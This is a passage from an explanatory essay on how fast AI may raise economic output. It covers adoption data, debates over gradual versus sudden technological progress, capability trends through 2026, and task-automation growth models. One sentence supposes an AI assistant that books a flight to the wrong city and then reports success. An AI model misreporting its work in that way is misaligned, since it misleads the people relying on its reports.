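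On a graph, the dip and the later rise look like a letter J. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9 percent higher than the official figure if such hidden investment in computer hardware and software had been counted. The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI just because productivity statistics are flat. But a technology that never pays off would also produce flat statistics, or a dip, so the curve cannot show that a rise is coming.

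### Trying AI, using it and reorganising around it

People who say that AI is spreading at record speed often mean that many people have tried it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the usual example, that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor object in their guide that the popular chart of this record compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until friends join, and with services that required an invitation or a subscription. ChatGPT apparently took about another year to reach 200 million users.

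Time spent using AI is more informative than the share of people who use it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached 20 percent after three years. But adults used AI for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of their working hours. If AI saved a quarter of the time in those hours, it would have raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, given how few hours people used it, AI may have spread more slowly than the personal computer, which cost far more to try. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that smartphones and search engines are a better comparison, and that a survey of adults misses the AI that companies build into their own systems.

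It also matters which features people use, and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day. Most American doctors said they used AI, but many were counting tools that transcribe dictated notes. In 2024, only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent in 2023.

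These figures are now old, but the 2026 survey of executives described earlier shows a similar gap. Most of the executives' firms used AI, but the executives used it for only about 4 percent of a 40-hour week, and few reported any effect on their firm. This suggests that few of the firms have reorganised around AI.

Software companies are probably the furthest along in adopting AI. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, some of them now write very little code by hand, and Anthropic's coding tool has written about 90 percent of its own code. This weakens one of the original essay's reasons for expecting slow change, that people still had to write a great deal of ordinary software to turn a model into a product.

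Other industries are well behind software development in adopting AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that coding assistants became widespread among developers within one to four years of release. Medical AI that matches human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training. Small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60 percent of the world's workers, often lack the expertise or money to install AI. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) found that construction, wholesale trade and small businesses were making little use of AI.

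A delay of three to five years in medicine, where errors can kill, is much shorter than the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, so the time taken to approve individual products can't explain their forecast by itself. The forecast can still be right if each improvement in AI has to go through approval again, or if reorganising a hospital takes much longer than installing a tool in it.

### AI that installs itself

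The comparison with electric motors may fail because people had to work out how to use the motors and rebuild their workplaces, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could do much of this work itself. It could read a company's manuals, ask employees how they handle unusual cases, write the software that connects it to old databases and learn from its mistakes. An employer would need to do little more than it does for a new remote employee. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes this argument to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. *the coming acceleration*, from the American think tank AEI, suggests that AI able to improve itself could shorten diffusion from decades to years.

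Established companies could also adopt AI slowly without holding up the economy, because new ones might replace them. *Lab vs. Life* describes a scenario in which start-ups, or countries with few regulations, adopt AI early and outcompete everyone else, much as Uber grew by disregarding taxi laws. How long this would take depends on how fast the newcomers grow. If firms run mostly by AI begin with 1 percent of an industry's sales and double their share every year, they pass half in the sixth year. If their share grows by 20 percent a year, passing half takes 22 years.

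People who expect slow change reply that many of the obstacles have nothing to do with know-how. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists court cases, regulation, old computer systems and political opposition, and argues that others dismiss these with a vague remark about competition. A doctor who follows a chatbot's bad advice is still liable for malpractice. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks, and a lack of know-how is not the main reason. New firms also need physical capital, and even if an AI designs a better power station, someone still has to build it.

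Trust may take the longest to build, because it depends on a track record. If a system causes one serious accident in ten thousand uses, a hospital or an insurer can learn very little from a hundred trouble-free trials. A more intelligent system might cause fewer accidents, but people would still need to see enough uses to believe that it was safer.

Gains for one firm also don't always benefit society. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of legal services, where competition can turn higher productivity into an arms race. If AI lets both sides of a lawsuit file ten times as many documents, the judge has more to read and neither side is better off.

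Each argument is convincing for different kinds of work. AI could spread very quickly in marketing, software or translation, where newcomers need few permits and little equipment, and customers can often judge the result. It would spread more slowly in medicine, transport and construction, where the obstacles are partly a matter of choice. *Lab vs. Life* concludes that the normal-technology view relies on people resisting the temptation to take humans out of the loop. Kulveit and colleagues, whose account of gradual disempowerment appears in the previous section, expect competition between companies and countries to weaken that resistance. A rule that requires a human signature will slow AI only as long as voters and governments keep it and the person signing reads the document.

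### What the two camps agree on

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027* disagree about nearly everything in the long run, but much less about the next few years. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, sets out the views the two sides share. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. Until strong AGI exists, both sides expect AI to behave as a normal technology, with industries handing over tasks gradually as they come to trust it. If companies developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade, both agree the results would not be normal at all.

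Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether strong AGI could be developed in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would require a long period of feedback from real-world use, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. *AI 2027* expects automated AI research to speed up progress, and its three authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

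Both groups expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but neither would have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website by the end of 2029. Doing a task well on average is much easier than never failing badly at it, and an assistant that sometimes books a flight to the wrong city and then reports success needs supervision.

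They agreed that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but in 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. This casts more doubt on forecasts of what AI can do than on forecasts of its adoption, because a mathematical proof doesn't need the patients, permits or customers that adoption often depends on.

### What adoption data could settle

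Both camps expect adoption to be slow before strong AGI, so slow adoption today is not evidence for one over the other. The trend in adoption would be better evidence than its current level.

If AI can increasingly install itself, the time between a model's release and its routine use should shorten with each generation, even at firms that did nothing to prepare, whereas if people and organisations set the pace, better models should make little difference to that delay. OpenAI employs engineers who help customers such as John Deere, the farm machinery maker, fit its models to their business. Fewer hours of such help per comparable installation would also suggest that AI was taking over the work of integration. A rise in the number of these engineers would be ambiguous, because it could also mean that more customers were signing up.

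Comparing similar tasks under different rules would also help, such as drafting a contract for a company's own use and giving legal advice to the public. If AI took over the first and hardly touched the second, the likely reason would be law and liability, which more capable AI alone would not remove. To test whether newcomers can go around slow incumbents, researchers could track the share of sales that goes to young companies with very few employees, and whether that share is growing by 20 percent a year or doubling. Surveys that cover only whether a firm uses AI are not enough to settle these questions.

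## Whether technologies advance by small steps or sudden leaps

Past adoption would be a poor guide to the future if AI could suddenly become far more capable. Economic historians have long disagreed about whether technologies make such leaps. Some think nearly all progress comes from small improvements to existing technologies, while others think the most important advances are new technologies that no amount of improvement to old ones would have produced.

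### The case for small steps

The American economic historian Nathan Rosenberg thought people paid too much attention to the moment of invention. In his account, a new technology is usually unreliable and too expensive at first, and often does the job worse than what it will eventually replace. Most of its value comes later, as engineers refine it, manufacturers learn to build it for less, and users find faults that its designers could not have foreseen.

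A new technology may also have to wait for other inventions. Scientists at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, helped to invent the laser around 1960. According to Rosenberg, the company's patent lawyers at first saw no reason to patent it, because they couldn't think what light had to do with telephones. Lasers became essential to telephone networks only after other researchers had made glass fibre clear enough to carry light over long distances. *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change* (Vickers and Ziebarth, 2019) gives the car as another example. Cars needed roads, and they could help suburbs grow only once local governments had written zoning codes for new housing.

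The economist Amar Bhidé applies Rosenberg's view to AI in Project Syndicate's *The Boring Truth About AI*. He describes the development of steam engines, aeroplanes, antibiotics and mRNA vaccines as a "massively multiplayer game" in which many people gradually overcome unforeseen problems. He expects AI to develop gradually too, more like telephones or vaccines than nuclear weapons, and so to give courts and legislators time to adapt.

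Small improvements can add up to a large one. If engineers improve a machine by 5 percent a year, after 50 years it will perform about 11 times as well as it did at the start (1.05⁵⁰). Hardly anyone would notice the change from one year to the next, but someone who saw only the oldest and newest machines might well assume there had been a breakthrough in between.

ITIF's *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (September 2025) traces a long, gradual history for AI. The mathematics of neural networks dates from the 1940s, and researchers demonstrated machine learning in the 1950s. The essay attributes AI's recent success to internet data, faster processors and cheap cloud computing rather than to any fundamental breakthrough. That may be right, but progress can still be very fast if companies put much more computing power behind old methods.

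### Rayon, petrol and steam engines

A few industries kept good enough records for researchers to compare small improvements with large ones. Hollander (1965), in *The Sources of Increased Efficiency*, studied plants where the chemical company DuPont made rayon, an artificial silk. DuPont gave him thirty years of detailed cost data and free access to the people who ran the plants. He traced cost reductions to particular technical changes, which he classed as major or minor by how difficult they had seemed beforehand. At most of the plants, minor changes produced more than two thirds of the savings from technical change. Hollander also thought that minor improvements would eventually run out without a major one.

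In work published in 1958 and 1962, the economist John Enos separated the savings American oil refiners made by introducing a new process from the savings they made later by improving it. New processes lowered costs by about 1.5 percent a year on average, and improvements lowered them by about 4.5 percent. Over twenty years, the first rate would reduce costs to 74 percent of their original level and the second would reduce them to 40 percent.

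Records of steam engines' efficiency go back to the eighteenth century, when mine owners wanted to know how much water an engine could pump for the coal it burned. Engineers expressed this as the engine's "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot with a bushel of coal (roughly 40 kilograms). The figures below are approximate, partly because the weight of a bushel varied.

| Engine | Duty, in millions | Compared with the row above |
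|---|---|---|
| Typical Newcomen engines, about 1770 | 6 | |
| John Smeaton's improved Newcomen engine, 1772 | 9.5 | 1.6 times |
| James Watt's engines, about 1780 | 20 | 2.1 times |
| Average Cornish engines, early 1840s | 60 | 3 times |

Thomas Newcomen's 1712 engine wasted fuel because cold water cooled the cylinder on every stroke and steam then had to reheat it. Smeaton kept Newcomen's design but built it more carefully, and got over 50% more work from the same coal. Watt's new idea was to condense the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot.

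The largest gain came afterwards in the mines of Cornwall, where engineers used steam at higher pressure and made many smaller changes to boilers, valves and insulation. From 1811 they published monthly figures for one another's engines, so everyone could see which arrangements worked best. Duty rose tenfold in about seventy years, an average of a little over 3 percent a year. Watt's famous condenser accounted for one of the little more than three doublings in that rise.

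These studies are good evidence that refinement matters more than most people assume. But each follows a single product or job, so it leaves out anything that made that product or job less important. Hollander's figures for rayon don't include the effect of nylon, which DuPont itself announced in 1938. Similarly, the amount of water pumped per bushel of coal doesn't reflect the steam engine's later use in pulling trains.

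### The case for leaps

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter wrote that however many mail coaches one adds, one never gets a railway. British mail coaches averaged about 10 miles an hour in the 1830s. If coach builders had improved that speed by 5 percent a year for fifty years, coaches would have reached 115 miles an hour, far faster than any horse can run. Steady growth over such a long time usually requires replacing the technology when it nears its limits.

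The economic historian Joel Mokyr combined both views in *The Lever of Riches* (1990). He distinguished "macroinventions", radical new ideas without a clear precedent, from "microinventions", the small steps that improve and adapt them. He thought microinventions accounted for most gains in productivity, as the rayon and refining studies suggest. But without occasional new macroinventions, each further improvement would bring less.

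Mokyr's account leaves open whether a radical invention makes performance jump. Rosenberg's point about poor first versions suggests that it usually doesn't. If a new machine starts out worse than the old one but improves faster, the two will be about equally good when the new one takes the lead. Performance would then begin to improve faster, but it wouldn't jump. It would jump only if something kept the new machine out of the competition until it was far ahead.

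### A search for jumps

AI Impacts, the group behind the 2023 survey of AI researchers, spent several years looking for jumps in the history of technology. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers about 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the progress of chess programs. For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier trend, either as a straight line or as steady percentage growth, depending on its shape so far. They counted the record as a discontinuity if the old trend would have needed ten years or more to reach it.

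Until 1919, for example, the fastest way to cross the Atlantic was by ocean liner. That year John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop in a converted bomber, at an average of 106 knots, about four times as fast as the best liner. At the rate liners had been getting faster, they would have needed another 351 years to match that speed.

Grace found ten events that clearly broke from a past trend, each producing more than a century of expected progress at once. Another five clearly produced jumps of between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 looked like jumps, but in trends so short or irregular that the jumps may not mean much. The table gives some of the largest jumps, with sizes from Grace and from AI Impacts (2015).

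| Event | Measure | Size of jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ship | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Time to send a short message | 1,335 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power for a given weight | About 6,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |

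Large jumps were rare: a given trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of one in any year. They accounted for about 14 percent of all the progress in the data. The rest came from smaller jumps and ordinary improvement, roughly as Rosenberg would have expected.

Nuclear weapons stand out even in this list. Over about a thousand years, people had raised the power of explosives from about half that of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice that of TNT. That is two doublings, or one every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Getting from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11 doublings, so the old trend would have needed more than 5,500 years. Grace (2015) puts the figure at about 6,000. (A straight line instead of steady percentage growth would give three million years, so the precise number matters little.)

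Several unusual conditions together made the sudden leap in explosive power possible. Earlier explosives released chemical energy, but nuclear weapons release energy from the atomic nucleus, which holds far more for a given weight. A nuclear explosion also needs a minimum amount of material to sustain the chain reaction. Physicists discovered fission only in 1938, and by the time anyone knew that a bomb was possible, governments already had reason to make an enormous effort to build one. The United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on that effort.

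AI has some of these features. Companies are spending far more on it than the Manhattan Project cost, and some abilities may appear only above a certain level of performance. But researchers have known for decades that AI would be valuable, and companies have sold each improved version, whereas there was no commercial market for intermediate steps towards a nuclear bomb.

### Which trends, and which measure

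AI Impacts looked mainly at trends that somebody thought might contain a jump, and Discover reported that it offered between $50 and $500 for strong historical examples. Nearly a third of the trends contained a large, clear jump, but Grace warns that this share could at best suggest an upper limit for technologies in general. The researchers also found many jumps where they had not been looking for them, so people's suggestions were not a very good guide.

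Jumps were most common in features of a product that were not its main purpose, such as a ship's size. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting small and doubtful ones, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. This may be because when many people are already trying to improve something, they quickly find most of the easy gains, and no one is likely to leap far ahead. Grace raises this idea but does not test it. If it is right, AI's performance should improve fairly smoothly, because thousands of engineers at rival companies are trying to raise it.

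The same event can look sudden or gradual depending on what one measures. In 1858, the first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to transmit a 98-word message, while the fastest ships took more than a week to cross. The time to send 140 characters, which AI Impacts measured, fell abruptly, but a letter of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons were a huge leap in explosive power for a given weight, but Grace found no clear sign that they were a cheaper way to cause an explosion.

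The assumed shape of the earlier trend can matter just as much. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, which was a jump of 400 years if ships would otherwise have grown at a steady rate. But the growth of British warships had been accelerating, and if that trend is extended, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

Steady progress in one respect can also cause a jump in another. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, as fast as a good liner in 1909, but early planes could travel only hundreds of feet. Planes became faster and flew farther over the sixteen years after the Wrights' first, but their extra speed didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles. The record then jumped, because it reflected all the speed planes had gained by that point.

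The first intercontinental missile is an even clearer case. A missile has no power for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it starts out at about 7,000 knots. The first one to cross was therefore bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace points out that someone who had been following the speeds of rockets could have predicted this.

Many jumps also marked the start of faster progress. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate of improvement changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance, work only when they are cold. Between 1911 and 1986, researchers raised the record temperature for a working superconductor from about 4 to about 30 degrees above absolute zero. Then they found a new family of materials, and by 1988 the record was about 125 degrees.

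### AI's progress on one scale

It is hard to track AI's progress over several years with a single test, because the best models usually approach full marks within one to three years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, and scores all other models relative to these. According to Globaia, a website that charts the index, older scores can shift by a few points when Epoch adds new results.

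In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning, or "thinking", models. The best score has since risen by about 14 points a year, up from about 6 with earlier models. Thirteen reasoning models set new records up to June 2026, by about two points each on average and six at most.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether this change is real by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI's abilities and checking how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best description was a jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. This resembles the history of superconductors, though on a smaller scale. The fourth measure, which tests models on machine-learning problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

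The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, so AI companies can train models on huge numbers of problems. Progress may have been slower at work that is harder to check.

In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. The previous record was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch's trend line, fitted to models released up to June, gives about 168 for that date, with a 90 percent range of 164 to 174. The new record was at the top of that range and about six points above the line, which is about five months of progress at 14 points a year.

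This is far below AI Impacts' threshold of ten years. The slower trend from before reasoning models would have reached about 146 by November 2026, and Fable 5.2 is between four and five years ahead of even that trend. AI has therefore not made a sudden leap by the standard used for bridges and explosives.

But that standard is very hard for a fast-moving technology to meet. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend partly because explosives had barely improved for centuries. At AI's present rate, a ten-year jump would be 140 points, which is more than the roughly 120 points between Fable 5.2 and the weakest model in Epoch's data, a small chatbot from April 2023. AI could change enormously in a year or two without a jump that AI Impacts would count as a discontinuity.

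The straight line also depends on the scale. One measure in Epoch's report is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, judged by how long a skilled person would need. Epoch fits its trend to the logarithm of this length. If the length doubled every six months, its logarithm would rise in a straight line, but the tasks themselves would grow from one hour to sixteen in two years.

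### The mathematics of late 2026

AI's results in mathematics look much less smooth than the index. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

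On 24 November OpenAI released solutions to what the mathematician Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One is a method for linear programming, which finds the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest way to supply a chain of shops. The number of steps the method needs doesn't depend on how many digits the input numbers have. The other solution disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the shortest paths along the edges of many-dimensional shapes.

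Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model solved two open problems in black hole physics. In 30 hours it also translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades.

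A chart of famous problems solved by AI each year would show a jump at the end of 2026. Steady progress could have caused the jump by crossing a threshold, as with the first flight across the Atlantic. Epoch AI finds that a model's score on a single test follows an S-shaped curve as its index score rises. Several extra index points make almost no difference while the test is much too hard, but a few more can raise the score a great deal once the test is within reach. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

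Long proofs can have an especially sharp threshold, because one mistake can ruin the whole argument. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and a model's chance of an error at each step halves every six months.

| Time | Chance of an error at each step | Chance of completing the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 0.6% |
| 6 months | 2.5% | 8% |
| 1 year | 1.25% | 28% |
| 18 months | 0.63% | 53% |
| 2 years | 0.31% | 73% |

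The model improves at the same rate throughout, but anyone who looked only at finished proofs would see it fail almost every time at first and succeed more than half the time eighteen months later. Real models can also check their work and try again, so the numbers are only an illustration.

The October results fit this explanation fairly well. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the results amount to solutions or progress on about 9 percent of them. One might expect this if the model's ability had just reached the easier end of a wide range of difficulty. OpenAI also made the change look more sudden by publishing everything on one day. Earlier in 2026, one of its models had already disproved an important conjecture in geometry.

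The Riemann hypothesis is harder to explain this way. If it is among the hardest problems in mathematics, AI should not have helped to prove it within weeks of solving a large batch of easier ones. But a problem that is hard for people may not be equally hard for AI. The solution to the invariant subspace problem is only five pages long, so the main difficulty was probably finding the right construction, and a model can try far more constructions than a person can. Progress may also have sped up in 2026. A later section discusses the evidence for this, a faster improvement in how well OpenAI's models predict text.

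Researchers could test for a leap by giving OpenAI's 4,000 problems to models from 2024 and 2025. If AI improved steadily, the older models should solve a few of them, and each generation should get further on the ones it fails to solve. If even the models from early 2026 made no progress, a real leap would be more likely. Without such a test, a threshold seems the best explanation for most of these results, because the index rose only modestly above its trend at the same time.

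### Steady progress and sudden effects

Steady progress could also affect society suddenly. Suppose the cost of AI bookkeeping halves every year. If every firm now pays between $20 and $30 an hour for this work, AI goes from more expensive than the current rate at every firm to cheaper at every firm in seven months. If firms pay anything from $5 to $80, the same change takes four years. Firms would then need more time to reorganise, as they did with electric motors, but the incentive to switch could arrive very quickly in an occupation where the work and the pay vary little between firms.

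AI would reach these thresholds at different times in different occupations, so national statistics could change gradually while some groups of workers lost most of their income within a year or two.

High scores can also have little effect if the tests don't measure what employers need. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two with the highest index scores. Those two were roughly level on the index, but Fable 5.2 did 17 percentage points better on the real tasks. A difference of a few points on the index may therefore be of very little help to an employer deciding which model to use, or whether to use one at all.

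Several of the largest jumps in AI Impacts' data changed little outside their own field. The ship *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. By contrast, penicillin saved a great many lives, but Grace found no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis. Doctors already had an effective but very unpleasant treatment, and deaths were falling quickly.

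Nuclear weapons had a sudden effect. The United States dropped one on Hiroshima three weeks after the first test, because a single government could use the bomb without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. Someone who used AI to make a biological weapon would not have to wait for others either. Steady progress is therefore more reassuring about jobs, where millions of employers have to change what they do, than about catastrophes that a few people could cause.

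Bhidé argues that courts and governments will have time to adapt, but to do so they must also know what is coming. In the early 1950s, an engineer could calculate how fast a missile had to go to cross an ocean, and watch rockets approach that speed. If Epoch's trend continues, the best AI model will score about 180 in September 2027, but nobody yet knows which jobs such a model could do or which weapons it could help to build.

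## How far tasks that machines cannot do hold back growth

Jones expects weak links, the necessary tasks that improve slowly, to delay large economic gains from AI. The idea draws partly on the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model of production, in which one bad part can ruin an otherwise excellent product. According to Conversable Economist (2026), the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 partly inspired the model. A rubber seal called an O-ring had turned brittle in the cold and leaked.

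### From one trip to the whole economy

A trip between two cities might take five hours: one to reach the airport, two waiting there, one in the air and one to reach the hotel. If planes became infinitely fast, the trip would still take four hours, so a traveller could make only 25 percent more trips. If the wait at the airport also disappeared, the trip would take two hours, and the traveller could make 2.5 times as many trips as at first. Removing the ride to the airport as well would cut the trip to one hour and allow five times as many. The number of trips would become unlimited only if the ride to the hotel also took no time.

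People can partly make up for a shortage of one thing with more of another. The elasticity of substitution, written here as e, measures how easily they can do this. If one input becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to another, buyers use about e percent less of it relative to the other. An elasticity of zero means the inputs are used in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. When e is below 1, whichever input is scarce holds back total output.

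Suppose that tasks with a share s of total spending become unlimited, while the amount of every other task stays fixed. If e is below 1, output grows by a factor of

(1 − s)^(−e/(1 − e)).

This follows from the standard model, in which output raised to the power (e − 1)/e equals a weighted sum of the amounts of all tasks, each raised to the same power. That power is negative when e is below 1, so the term for an unlimited task shrinks to zero. The remaining terms make up 1 − s of the original total, and solving for output gives the formula. With e = 0.5, the factor is 1/(1 − s). The trip follows the same rule. The flight took a fifth of the time, so the factor is 1/0.8, or 1.25.

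| Share of spending on tasks that become unlimited | Output multiplied by, if e = 0.3 | If e = 0.5 | If e = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50 percent | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90 percent | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99 percent | 7.2 | 100 | 1 million |

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, so Jones calculates that unlimited software would make the country 2 percent richer. Most of the gain from automation comes from the last tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (e) is 0.5, automating the first half of the economy doubles output, while going from 90 to 99 percent multiplies it by ten.

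The result also depends heavily on the elasticity, e. At 0.9, unlimited software would raise output by 20 percent, and automating half of the economy would multiply output by 512. At 1 or above, a single unlimited task would make total output unlimited. This sounds absurd, since free software would not bring unlimited food, but much of the absurdity comes from assuming an unlimited amount of software. With an elasticity of exactly 1, a millionfold increase in software would raise output by only about 32 percent.

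Holding all other tasks fixed is a pessimistic assumption, because people whose work AI takes over can move to the work that remains. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and so has more time to understand clients and test a strategy. Suppose office wages, other wages and capital each make up a third of national income, and AI takes over all office work. With e = 0.5, output rises by 50 percent if the office workers stop working. If they all move into the other jobs and do them as well as the people already there, output doubles. The real gain would probably fall in between, since few accountants could quickly become electricians.

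### What automation has done since 1950

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, searched American economic records for the effects of weak links. No statistical office measures what share of tasks machines did in each decade, so they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one. By its estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, which means employers automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

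Total factor productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year over that period. Jones and Tonetti divide this growth into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead.

The baseline is how fast people get better at individual tasks, plus any improvement from other sources. Machines' lead is how much faster they improve than people do, in percentage points a year. Estimated growth is the baseline plus capital's share times machines' lead. With capital's share at 35 percent, that is −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2 percent a year.

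The baseline is so low because people have concentrated on fewer tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, labour productivity rose by 2.3 percent a year. Automation left more workers for each remaining task, which by itself would have raised productivity by about 2.4 percent a year, so none of the growth is due to people getting better at the tasks themselves. Jones and Tonetti find this plausible. They suggest that without a computer, today's college graduate is probably not much better at writing essays than a graduate in 1950. Official statistics count the rise in education separately. In all five industries they studied, machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people, and in computer manufacturing the gap was at least 9.5 points.

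In Jones and Tonetti's model, automating a task brings no immediate gain, because employers switch when a machine costs the same as a worker. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving. They calculate that if employers had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its later productivity growth, even if machines had kept improving just as fast at the tasks they already did.

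These numbers depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimate of the rate of automation. If the true rate was half that estimate, machines' lead in private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and in software it would become negative. In a January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. Few people would doubt that computers have improved faster than their users, but the size of the lead across the whole economy is very uncertain.

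### How low is the elasticity?

Economists have mostly estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily one replaces the other. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies whose estimates average 0.3, and two recent papers with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower, because those estimates include cases where employers hand a task over to machines.

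A computer chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers and related technology fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. When something becomes cheap and plentiful, its share of income falls if its elasticity of substitution with other inputs is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, suggests that AI's share could fall in the same way, with the high incomes going to whatever remains scarce.

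But computers' share fell surprisingly little. With an elasticity of 0.3 and no new uses for computers, each doubling of computing relative to total output would have cut that share by four fifths, and the many doublings since 2000 would have left almost nothing. People must have kept finding new uses that nearly made up for the falling price. The record is therefore good evidence that computing alone cannot replace everything else, but poor evidence for an elasticity as low as 0.3.

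Jones and Tonetti have lowered the elasticity they use. Their slides from January 2026 used 0.5, the value in Anthropic's scenarios for 2030. They used 0.3 in March, and a version that a critic discussed in July used 0.2. If AI made all office work unlimited and that work was a third of the economy, output would rise by 50 percent with an elasticity of 0.5, 19 percent with 0.3 and 11 percent with 0.2. Jones's published essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, has a similar example in which, Conversable Economist reports, replacing half of all inputs would raise GDP by 19 percent. That matches an elasticity of 0.2.

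### A slow explosion

These one-off gains are not forecasts, because automation will continue and new ideas will improve the machines. Jones and Tonetti therefore simulate an economy in which output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. In the slower of two versions, machines keep the 3.6-point lead they have had across private business. In the faster version, machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, with a 9.5-point lead.

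Growth in the slower version rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. What happens after that depends on whether people keep any tasks.

| Tasks that only people can do | Labour share in the long run | Growth in the long run, slower version |
|---|---|---|
| None after some date | 0 | Explosive |
| A share that shrinks forever without reaching zero | About 64 percent | About 19 percent a year |
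| 3 percent of tasks, permanently | 100 percent | About 0.5 percent a year |

If machines can eventually do everything, workers end up with none of the income, as in Restrepo's model. If people keep even 3 percent of tasks for good, workers end up with all of it, because machines make everything else almost free. Growth then falls to the rate at which people improve at those last tasks. Yet the three paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years, so economic data from the next few decades could not show which one the economy was on. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarises a talk in which Jones and Tonetti put infinite income about two centuries away, if machines can do everything. (Infinite income is what the equations give when growth keeps accelerating. In reality, a shortage of something the model leaves out, such as land or energy, would stop it first.)

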